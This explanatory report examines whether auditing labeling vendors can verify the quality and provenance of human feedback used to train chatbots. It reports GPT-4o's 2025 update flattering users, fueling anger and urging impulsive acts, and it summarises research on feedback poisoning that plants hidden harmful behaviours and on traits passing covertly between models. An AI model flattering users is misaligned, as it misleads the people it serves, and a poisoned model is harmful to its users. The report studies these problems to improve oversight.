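# Can supply chain auditing verify the quality and provenance of AI training feedback?

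## What is AI training feedback, and what would an audit of it check?

AI training feedback consists of human judgments about an AI model's outputs, which the developer uses to change how the model behaves. A person may compare two answers, rate one, correct it, or write criteria for a good answer. These judgments influence how readily a chatbot flatters its users, when it refuses a request and how it responds to someone in distress. Developers collect some feedback from their own staff and users, but they buy a great deal from labeling vendors, companies that recruit and manage people (annotators) to make the judgments. The developer seldom meets the annotators. It receives files of their judgments, along with the vendor's assurance that suitable people made them with care.

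Clothing brands have had a similar arrangement for about three decades. A brand orders shirts from a factory it does not own, promises customers that the factory treats its workers decently, and relies on inspectors to check. An audit of a labeling vendor would borrow from this practice. Whether this can work depends on what the auditor would check, which in turn depends on how a labeler's judgment gets into a model.

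### From one comparison to a trained model

Privacy International's explainer on data labeling, *Humans in the AI loop*, divides the training of a large language model into three stages. First, the model learns patterns from a huge amount of unlabeled text. Then it learns from examples that people have labeled or written. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from a second model trained on human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

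Suppose a user pastes in a plan for opening a café and asks whether it is any good. The developer has its model write two answers. Answer A praises the plan warmly. Answer B praises the location but points out that the rent would take up most of the projected income. An annotator sees both answers, along with guidelines that tell her to mark down flattery. Real annotation work can be similar. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported on internal OpenAI documents in which contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies, partly to make it less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

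She picks B. The developer receives a table row with the prompt, the two answers, the letter B, and perhaps an account number and a time stamp. The letter is the same whether she weighed the rent against the income, liked the shorter answer, or clicked without reading.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. Engineers commonly start from a copy of a language model and alter its last layer so that it puts out a single number, a score, instead of text. They then fit the scores to the recorded picks with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

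P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Here P is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, P is one half. If A scores one point higher, P is 73 percent; two points higher, 88 percent; three points higher, 95 percent. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. A score can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with another score for the same prompt.

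Suppose the reward model initially scores the flattering answer 1 and the candid one 0. The formula then gives the annotator's actual choice, B, a probability of 27 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to raise that probability, and does the same across many thousands of comparisons, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice. The adjustment to the gap between the two scores is proportional to one minus the probability the reward model gave the recorded choice. A choice given 73 percent therefore has a weight of 0.27, while a choice given 27 percent has a weight of 0.73. As a result, a careless choice that contradicts the reward model's current scores changes them more than a careful choice that agrees with them.

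The formula also has no variable for the annotator. In its plain form, it assumes that everyone judges on one common scale, with some noise, so a specialist's careful judgment counts the same as a layperson's guess. A developer can give some annotators more weight, but only if it knows who they are, and that information comes mostly from the vendor.

In the final step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No person reads most of these answers. The annotator's choice of B for the café plan now has a small effect on replies about other subjects, such as poems, symptoms and tax returns, and nobody can easily trace that effect back to the choice.

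### What else shapes a model, and how much of it is bought

Annotators' comparisons are now one of several sources of training feedback. Developers also write down principles. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec. In a method Anthropic described in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers against such principles, and its choices, called AI feedback, replace the annotator's. In that early work, AI feedback supplied the signal for harmlessness, while people still made the comparisons for helpfulness. Users also contribute feedback by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program runs, training can use that check instead of anyone's opinion.

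Judging from the reporting, expert grading criteria have grown fastest. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine that drew on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes why developers turned to these criteria. Training on people's grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful, except in software, where code can be tested. Developers therefore began paying professionals in other fields to write rubrics, which serve as something like a test. A rubric is a detailed checklist of what a good legal memo or financial analysis, for example, must contain. Other people, or a model, then grade answers against it. Because one rubric can be used to score a great many answers, a mistake in it matters more than a mistake in a single comparison.

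Purchased human feedback still involves a large number of people. OpenAI's contractor projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Mercor, a San Francisco vendor founded in 2023, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it (roughly $560 million) from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarized in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors.

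Spending is a poor guide to influence, though. A lawyer's judgments cost far more than the same number from a model, so humans probably account for a much larger share of the spending than of the judgments. Much of the money also pays for professional skill, which has little to do with flattery or candor. Mercor itself forecasts that foundation-model companies will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated software environments in which models practice tasks, and this kind of training may replace human feedback in some areas. Still, Cox's documents show that hired contractors were rating a leading chatbot for sycophancy in late 2026, so at least some of the feedback that bears on a model's values comes through the vendors.

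### From developer to annotator

In the simplest supply chain, a developer orders work from a vendor, the vendor runs it through a platform, and annotators log in to the platform. In practice, more parties may be involved. For example, a woman whom Dzieza calls Katya answered a LinkedIn post from the company Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. The post led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer asked about her résumé. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check, installed monitoring software and joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics.

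Her output then went to reviewers elsewhere. Some workers write rubrics, and some grade them. Others use the rubrics to grade a chatbot's answers, write the ideal answer, or write out the reasoning that leads to it. A piece of feedback can therefore have several makers, so the question of who produced it may have no single answer, even when everyone is honest.

Platform names do not always reveal who owns them. Privacy International, citing an investigation by The Verge, reports that Kenyan annotators on Remotasks did not know it was a subsidiary of Scale AI, and that neither company's website mentioned the other. Privacy International also mentions speculation that Surge AI is the parent company of the platform DataAnnotation. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists both Surge and DataAnnotation among the middlemen that supply developers such as OpenAI and Meta. If the speculation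 is right, a buyer who splits an order between the two to spread its risk is still relying on one supplier.

Feedback vendors are now big companies. Mercor announced a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, twice its valuation a year earlier. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing. Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* reports that Scale AI has more than 1,300 employees and that Meta, which develops its own models, took a 49 percent stake in it in 2025. So a buyer can also be part owner of a vendor that sells to its rivals.

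Vendors' figures for their workforces need careful reading. Mercor's chief executive claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company's network has more than five million experts. Dzieza reported in March, also from Mercor, that around 30,000 professionals worked on the platform in a given week. Both numbers may be correct, since the first seems to count everyone who has joined and the second only those who are working. But a developer that buys access to five million experts has learned very little about the few hundred who will handle its project.

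Pay varies widely. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily tally by the job board AITraining.jobs, showed on December 4 that for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered a little over four times as much as the worst-paying. The gap between countries has been wider. Privacy International's explainer gives somewhat older figures of $10 to $25 an hour for annotators in the United States and as little as $2 in Kenya for the same type of task. Advertised rates also may not last. Dzieza describes a Meta project on which about 5,000 people earned $21 an hour tagging Instagram videos, until Mercor closed it and invited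 them to a new project that paid $16 for identical work.

Secrecy is common throughout the supply chain. Katya's managers identified her project's owner only as "the client", which Dzieza found to be standard. Projects have codenames, such as "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst", which Kenyan annotators worked on. Workers who discover the customer's name are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues, and one Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in such terms as improving models "for a top AI lab". Some workers are so afraid of breaching confidentiality that they invent codenames for the codenames when they post in public forums. Others do know who the customer is. Cox's sources knew they were working on OpenAI's models, and the Instagram taggers knew Meta was involved. One reason for the secrecy is commercial, since a list of the tasks a developer is buying would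 reveal to competitors what its next model is meant to do.

This confidentiality is still a serious obstacle for an auditor. Factory inspectors rely heavily on interviewing workers, but an annotator who does not know the client cannot tell an auditor whose rules she was applying, and one who does know may break her contract by answering. Unless the developer and the vendor both release annotators from these terms, an auditor cannot usefully question the people who know best how the feedback was produced.

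### What counts as an audit

An audit is a planned examination of evidence against stated criteria. The auditor has some independence from the people who did the work and reports the findings. People in this industry use the word "audit" loosely, so it helps to distinguish it from related terms.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who usually pays | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's quality control | The vendor's staff and its senior annotators | The vendor | Corrected or rejected work, dismissals |
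| Buyer's audit | The buyer's staff, or a firm it hires | The buyer | A report to the buyer |
| Social audit | Usually a private inspection firm | The brand or, often, the factory | Findings on working conditions against a code of conduct |
| Certification | A certification body | The company that wants the certificate | A certificate, valid for a fixed period |

Quality control is continuous and internal. On the OpenAI projects that Cox describes, some contractors review other contractors' work and check it for signs of AI use. Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and removes anyone it catches. That may well be true, and the dismissals Cox reports suggest that Mercor enforces this rule. But the number of people a vendor has caught doesn't show outsiders how many it has missed, and the vendor has little reason to look for a figure that would embarrass it in front of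 customers.

Certification involves audits, but the customer sees only confirmation that the organization met a given standard on given dates. The value of a certificate therefore depends on what the standard covers. An information-security certificate covers how a company protects data. A vendor could legitimately hold one while half its annotators clicked at random, because information-security standards don't cover whether annotators read the answers.

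Social audits, which clothing brands rely on, check wages, hours and safety. Such an audit of a labeling vendor would be worth doing for the workers' sake and might reveal causes of bad feedback, such as deadlines that leave no time to read, but it would not examine the feedback itself. An audit of training feedback has to cover more than a factory audit does because a developer can learn much less from inspecting a label such as "B" than a clothing brand can from inspecting a shirt.

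### Four claims in one delivery

A vendor that hands over a file of comparisons is making four claims about it, whether or not the contract spells them out:

1. The judgment is sound, meaning that it expresses the careful assessment the guidelines asked for.
2. The person named in the vendor's records made it.
3. A human being made it, and not an AI model.
4. The work took place under the stated conditions: the instructions, the time allowed, the pay, the country, the permitted tools.

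Soundness is a matter of quality. The rest concern provenance, which covers who or what produced the feedback, where, when and under which instructions. Recent cases show that feedback can easily meet one standard and fail the other, so verified staff and tidy records don't establish that a vendor's judgments are good.

One contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox about sometimes choosing answers at random without paying attention to them, and sometimes picking the worst one as sabotage. If that account is accurate, an identity check would have found nothing wrong, and there was no machine-made text to detect. The contract and pay records would probably have looked clean too, even though the judgments were worthless or harmful.

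Another contractor, on OpenAI's projects, admitted to using AI for the work and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the submissions. The person on record had submitted the work, and its quality may have been good. An expert repeating the same comparisons might have agreed with every one. The developer would still not have received the independent human judgment it paid for, because a chatbot's judgments reproduce the preferences it learned in training. If the holder of an approved account instead rents it to a more capable stranger, the vendor's record of who gave the feedback is false, even though the feedback is human and possibly excellent.

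Working conditions are the hardest thing to check from records. A television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris worked under software that tracked his time to the second, and he feared dismissal if he exceeded the target for a task. He switched the software off while he read the instructions, and when he ran over the target he stopped the clock and kept working unpaid. His work may have been more careful than the schedule allowed. A retail expert on another project, whose target had fallen from eight hours per task to three and a half, switched off the same software to get help from ChatGPT and Copilot, then asked another chatbot to make the result sound human. An auditor who compared the logs with the targets could have passed both workers, and even one who noticed the missing time could not have told from the logs which worker was conscientious.

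Each claim also requires its own kind of evidence. To test soundness, someone competent has to re-judge a sample of the items, insert items with known answers, or measure how much annotators agree with one another. Checking identity requires documents and live checks of who is at the keyboard. The finished text may not show whether a human did the thinking, so checking that requires evidence about the process. Checking working conditions requires payroll data and frank interviews, which the confidentiality terms hinder.

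Judging the quality of feedback sometimes depends on knowing its provenance. If nobody at the developer can tell whether an answer about maritime insurance is right, the annotator's credentials are most of the reason for trusting her verdict. If someone else used her account, that reason is gone, though the verdict may still be correct. Feedback about values is similar, since no answer key specifies how blunt a chatbot should be about a bad café plan. The developer wants to know what a certain kind of person, following certain instructions and taking reasonable care, would think best. It can't tell whether the feedback it bought reflects that without knowing who judged and how.

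## How can bad feedback change what a model values?

One careless click among many thousands does almost no damage. Much more depends on whether the errors cancel out or lean the same way.

Suppose a developer asks careful annotators to compare an honest answer with a flattering one, like the two replies about the café plan, and 60 percent choose the honest one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices best when it scores the honest answer higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

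Now suppose that 20 percent of the labels flip at random. In every 100 comparisons, 48 of the 60 choices for the honest answer stay the same, and 8 of the 40 choices for flattery become choices for honesty. The honest answer still wins 56 percent of comparisons, but the reward gap shrinks to 0.24. Suppose instead that no labels flip, but 20 percent of annotators always choose the flattering answer, perhaps because they think the client wants a pleasant chatbot. The honest answer then gets 60 percent of the choices made by the other 80 percent of annotators, or 48 percent of all choices. The gap becomes -0.08, so the reward model now scores flattery slightly higher than honesty.

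The biased annotators did this with fewer wrong labels. If they had judged carefully, they would have chosen the honest answer 60 percent of the time, so their habit changed only 12 of every 100 labels, while the random flips changed 20. An auditor who only counted errors would rate the biased annotators as better.

Random label flips at a rate p multiply the honest answer's lead over 50 percent by 1 - 2p. The lead stays positive until half the labels are flipped, so a reward model can still detect it with enough labels. More labels from the same biased annotators wouldn't correct their shared bias. The share of biased annotators needed to reverse the result depends on how divided careful people are. If 60 percent of careful people favor the honest answer, just over a sixth of the annotators would be enough, but if 90 percent favor it, more than 44 percent would be needed. In the 90 percent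 case, a 20 percent rate of either error would do about equal harm, leaving the honest answer with 74 percent of the labels under random flips and 72 percent under shared bias. Shared bias is therefore most dangerous on questions that closely divide careful people, as questions of tact and candor often do.

### What training does with a small gap

A gap of -0.08 sounds harmless, but training can enlarge its effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

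new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the push toward high rewards. Take a model that at first gives the honest and the flattering answer equally often. If β is 1, training makes it reproduce the annotators' proportions exactly. If β is 10, a value picked here only for illustration, the results are very different:

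| Feedback | Honest answer wins | Reward gap | Honest answers after training with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators only | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 20% of annotators always choose flattery | 48% | -0.08 | 31% |

Random flips leave the model close to what careful feedback would have produced, but the shared bias causes it to flatter more than two-thirds of the time, even though most of its annotators were careful.

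Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models score sycophantic replies above truthful ones. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The team then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On the prompts where agreement scored higher, choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic. On the others, which were the majority, it made the model more truthful, so optimization isn't bad in itself.

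Annotators may favor agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are the bigger problem when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, an auditor should ask who wrote the prompts as well as who judged the answers.

### How much error models tolerate

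There is decent evidence that models can learn from noisy feedback. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3 8B, to write short Python programs, rewarding it for each test a program passed. They then corrupted the reward by inverting, with probability p, all the test results for a whole group of attempts at a problem. At every noise rate they tried up to 20 percent, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean rewards. At 30 percent it was about two points lower, and at 40 percent it dropped substantially. The same factor as before explains this, because inverting a group's results exactly reverses the training signal, leaving 1 - 2p of it on average. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the result at 20 percent noise is uncertain enough to allow for a loss of nearly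 three points.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that models learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. They rechecked the "wrong" answers and found that at least 16 percent were right. After they removed those, models trained on the remaining wrong answers were 8 to 10 percent less accurate than models trained on clean data. They also studied actual human mistakes, correcting 372 of 600 problems sampled from a popular dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected sample were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

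These results can both be right. Plesner and colleagues drew fresh errors each time a problem came up in training, so the errors tended to average out. A mistake in a dataset stays the same on every pass, so the model is repeatedly trained on the same error. A vendor's file of labels is more like the dataset.

Both experiments used tasks with checkable answers. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, come closer to the flattery example because they corrupted human preferences between chatbot replies. They trained a small model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and checked how often it ranked new pairs as the annotators had. Accuracy was 63.3 percent with clean labels and 62.9 percent with random flips at a 20 percent rate. When they instead flipped labels selectively to favor shorter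 answers, at the same rate, accuracy fell to 54.3 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The damage did not rise steadily with the rate (selective flips did more harm at 10 percent than at 20 percent), but selective flips were worse than random ones at every rate tested.

### The GPT-4o episode

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that showed this kind of bias. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By April 27 the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began a full rollback the next day.

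OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users.

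No audit of a labeling vendor would have caught this, because the ratings came from ChatGPT's users. Most of those ratings were probably sincere. OpenAI made its mistake when it combined and weighted its signals, so an auditor would have had to examine OpenAI's own process to find it.

OpenAI's own checks also failed, and the reason matters for audits. Before the launch, the company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the new reward signal also measured users' approval, so this test could miss the same problems as the training. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update based on the good numbers.

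### Preferences that pass from one model to another

Annotators who consult a chatbot could introduce a shared bias, since many of them may consult the same one. For example, chatbots acting as judges tend to favor answers that resemble their own writing. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they named subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student is a copy of the original model without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, it sometimes answers cats. This happened in the original experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and, less reliably, with a smaller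 open model.

The effect depends heavily on conditions. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent before training. They found no effect when they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on (the LoRA of their title), and concluded that the effect is fragile. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find an effect with full retraining, though in a far smaller model. They also found that preferences can pass between different models, but usually much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the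 median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 percent did, with a median increase of less than one point.

Annotators, however, mostly provide choices, which carry far less information than lists of numbers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choices are enough to pass on a preference. A neutral student model wrote number sequences, and a cat-loving copy of the same model picked among them. On 82 percent of test questions, the student trained on these picks with DPO favored cats more than a student trained on the reversed picks. The figure was 96 percent for lions but only 52 percent for pandas, which is about chance. The judge based these picks on its internal probabilities. When the team instead had it compare two sequences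 and choose one, as an annotator's chatbot would, the figures fell to 0, 12 and 34 percent, so the preference did not transfer.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge model only scored what a student model wrote. The student's preference shifted slightly toward the judge's favorite animal in 17 of 48 settings, but the researchers detected no shift when the judge was a different model from the student. With judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's own answers changed in 4 of 12 settings.

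For now, hidden transmission through an annotator's chatbot looks like a minor risk compared with the chatbot's visible preferences. It would be most likely where the chatbot and the model in training are closely related, for example if annotators on an OpenAI project used ChatGPT. Inspecting the data may not reveal it. Jürß and Liò (2026) note in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that no defense tested so far reliably finds or removes such a bias in filtered text. Their method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when they knew which model had produced the text, and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Provenance records would therefore make this kind of check considerably more useful.

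### Deliberate corruption

An attacker can change a model's behavior by corrupting very little of its feedback. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which corrupting 0.5 percent of the preference data gave a model a hidden harmful behavior, and others in which flipping 0.3 percent of the labels manipulated a model. In a delivery of 100,000 comparisons, 0.3 percent is 300, which a single annotator could supply. An auditor who rechecked 1,000 comparisons at random would expect to see about three flipped labels, and could easily mistake them for honest disagreement. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites results from the PoisonBench benchmark showing that a small increase in the share of corrupted data can change a model's outputs disproportionately.

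Theoretical results are more mixed. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that one annotator who strategically misreports preferences can, in the worst case, degrade the resulting model without limit. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis in which misleading the training may require adding many false preferences. The difficulty probably depends on the attacker's goal. Introducing a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances means overcoming little honest feedback, whereas changing how a model treats everyone means outweighing most of the other annotators. The occasional sabotage that a contractor described to Cox was far less targeted and acts much more like random noise.

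### Can later training repair the damage?

Developers can correct for errors whose pattern they know. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) shows mathematically how to recover the model that clean labels would have produced, provided the noise follows a known statistical rule. Real mistakes are less regular, because they are more common on some questions than others. Zhu and Kang tried several published remedies on data with half its answers wrong, and none did better than ordinary training. Cho and colleagues had more success with a method that gives less weight to unstable comparisons. With 20 percent of labels selectively flipped, it reached 58.3 percent accuracy, compared with 54.3 percent for DPO and 66.8 percent for the same method on clean labels.

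Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. A developer can use this method only if they already suspect this bias and can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied.

Further rounds of training on feedback from the same source can strengthen or weaken a bias. When Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round with their biased judge, the hidden preference grew stronger for all three animals if the student imitated the preferred sequences, and weaker for all three if it was trained with DPO. A second, sounder source of feedback can also suppress a bias without removing its cause. OpenAI says its primary reward signal did this for sycophancy until the April update changed the mix of reward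 signals.

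## Can the quality of feedback be checked from the labels?

A developer has to notice bias in feedback before repairing it, but often has little to examine except a file of annotators' choices. Some checks need only that file, while others need extra judgments, which an auditor can buy fairly cheaply. These checks are good at detecting annotators who guess, but much worse at showing whether a judgment about tact, harm or candor is sound.

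### Known answers, repeats and second opinions

A gold item is a task whose correct answer the auditor already knows, mixed in unannounced with ordinary work. For example, two replies might be identical except that one wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Anyone who reads them carefully and knows the answer will pick the other one. An annotator who clicks at random gets half of these items right on average, and has only about a 5 percent chance of getting at least eight out of ten.

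Partial carelessness is harder to catch. An annotator who reads four items out of five and clicks at random on the fifth will get 90 percent of the gold items right on average, and will pass the same eight-out-of-ten test 93 percent of the time. A longer test would distinguish her from a careful annotator, but every gold item is a paid judgment that adds nothing to the training data. Annotators who see the same items often enough can also learn to recognize them and warn each other. If the vendor writes the items, it can give its staff the answers, so an auditor needs items the vendor hasn't seen.

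An auditor can check an annotator's consistency without an answer key by showing her the same item again some days later and comparing her two labels. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several versions of this check. The auditor can repeat the item exactly, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or ask about a different case that depends on the same value. Swapping the order is especially good at exposing an annotator who always picks the answer on the left, because she contradicts herself every time. But an annotator who always picks the flattering answer passes all of these checks.

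In blind relabeling, a second competent person judges a random sample of the items without seeing the first person's answers, since people who see an answer tend to go along with it. Inspectors in other fields use this method, called a back-check, on one another's work. Unlike giving the first person the same items again, it can catch a consistent bias, provided the second person doesn't share it.

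### Agreement beyond chance

If several annotators judge the same items, an auditor can also measure how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because people who rarely use one of the labels will agree often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

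Suppose two annotators label the same replies A (acceptable) or B (needs a rewrite). They agree on 80 percent of the replies, and each uses A 70 percent of the time. If their choices were independent, they would both choose A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of replies and B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, so chance agreement is 58 percent. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement above chance that the annotators achieved, which here is (0.80 - 0.58) / (1 - 0.58), or about 0.52.

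The same 80 percent agreement can give very different values of kappa, depending on how often the annotators use each label. If each annotator used A half the time, kappa would be 0.60. If each used it 90 percent of the time, chance agreement would be 82 percent and kappa would be slightly negative, meaning they agreed less often than if they had labeled at random at those rates. A vendor that reports only the percentage leaves out how often each label was used, which a reader needs to interpret it. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement in larger groups of annotators, and alpha can handle missing labels and numerical ratings.

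### How many labels to check

If a share p of the items is bad, the chance that an auditor's random sample of n items contains none of them is (1 - p)^n. For p = 2 percent, this falls below 5 percent at n = 149, so an auditor who relabels 149 random items has a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad item. The required sample size is almost the same for a delivery of 100,000 labels as for one of ten million.

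Sampling a bad item helps only if the checker recognizes it. If each check recognizes only half of the bad items, the effective rate drops to 1 percent and the auditor needs 299 checks. For the targeted attacks that corrupt 0.3 percent of labels, the auditor would need 998 checks even if every check were perfect.

These figures are for finding one bad item. Estimating how many there are requires checking more items. If the true rate is 2 percent, a sample of 1,000 estimates it only to within about 0.9 percentage points. When a few people produce most of the bad work, it is more efficient to check more of an annotator's labels after finding a bad one. The auditor can do this only if the delivered data identifies who made each label, which vendors may not want to disclose.

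All of this assumes that a checker can tell a bad label from a good one, which is reasonable for a question about Australia's capital. But suppose the comparisons concern candor, and careful people split 60 to 40 on each one. Two careful people will then disagree on 48 percent of them. An auditor who relabels 149 items will find about 70 disagreements. If 2 percent of the labels are bad, about three of the 149 items will have bad labels, and nothing in the file will show which ones they are.

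Kappa also fails on these questions. With a 60–40 split on every comparison, two careful annotators agree 52 percent of the time, exactly as often as they would by chance, so their kappa is zero. Annotators who all follow the rule "pick the shorter answer" can score a perfect 1. Agreement also doesn't reveal the shared bias that turned the reward toward flattery when a fifth of the annotators always chose the flattering answer, because that bias lowers agreement only from 52 to 50 percent.

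Comparing totals is more informative. An auditor can recruit an independent panel, give it the same guidelines and 300 of the same comparisons, and count how often it prefers the honest answer. If the panel does so 60 percent of the time and the vendor's annotators do so 48 percent of the time, the gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This method can reveal a bias across a whole workforce without resolving any individual disagreement. But it doesn't show that the panel is right, and choosing the panel means deciding whose judgment the feedback should reflect.

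### What the annotators are for

Developers make that decision and seldom explain it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes three roles that annotators may have.

The first is extension, in which annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. If the designers think a label is wrong, they can overrule it, because the label was meant to reproduce their views.

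The second is evidence. Annotators know or reveal something the designers don't, so the designers would be irrational to ignore them. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, or what a community believes, such as whether most people in a country would find a joke offensive.

The third is authority. Annotators help decide how the system should behave, somewhat as a jury or a small legislature would, and their decision counts because of who they are. Coyne thinks a lone annotator lacks this authority, but a random or representative group might have it if the developer has also agreed to be guided by the group.

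Coyne notes that gold items fit extension, since they test whether annotators match the designers' answers. Agreement statistics fit extension and evidence about facts, where there is one standard for people to converge on. They are out of place when annotators represent a population or exercise authority, because a varied population should disagree. For an auditor, the three roles therefore lead to different work:

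| Role of the annotators | A question about the café plan | What the auditor should check | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply better follows our guidelines? | Match with the designers' own blind judgments | Error or unclear guidelines |
| Evidence about a fact | Is the reply right about the rent? | Expertise, accuracy on known cases, independence | Error or a hard question |
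| Evidence about a community | Which reply would most people find ruder? | Who took part, who dropped out, match with surveys | Often real differences between people |
| Authority | How blunt should a chatbot be? | Fair selection, free choice, whether every vote counted | The normal result of a vote |

The importance of provenance also varies. Under extension, an annotator who secretly asks a chatbot breaks the rules, but the training data may be no worse if her labels match the designers' views. With evidence about facts, the harm is greater, because ten annotators who consult the same chatbot provide something close to one opinion, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Under authority, a vote from a chatbot or from a stranger using a borrowed account has no standing, however sensible it is.

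Most annotation instructions don't state a role clearly. The annotator in the café example had guidelines telling her to mark down flattery, which suggests her role was extension. High agreement between her and her colleagues would show that they had understood the rule, but it would be no evidence that the public wants blunter chatbots or that bluntness is good for users. A developer who cites it as evidence of either has changed the annotators' role after the fact. Coyne recommends splitting a task into separate dimensions and designing the process for each one. An auditor could use the same split, using gold items to test factual accuracy but not for questions on which annotators are supposed to speak for other people.

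### Are the answers preferences at all?

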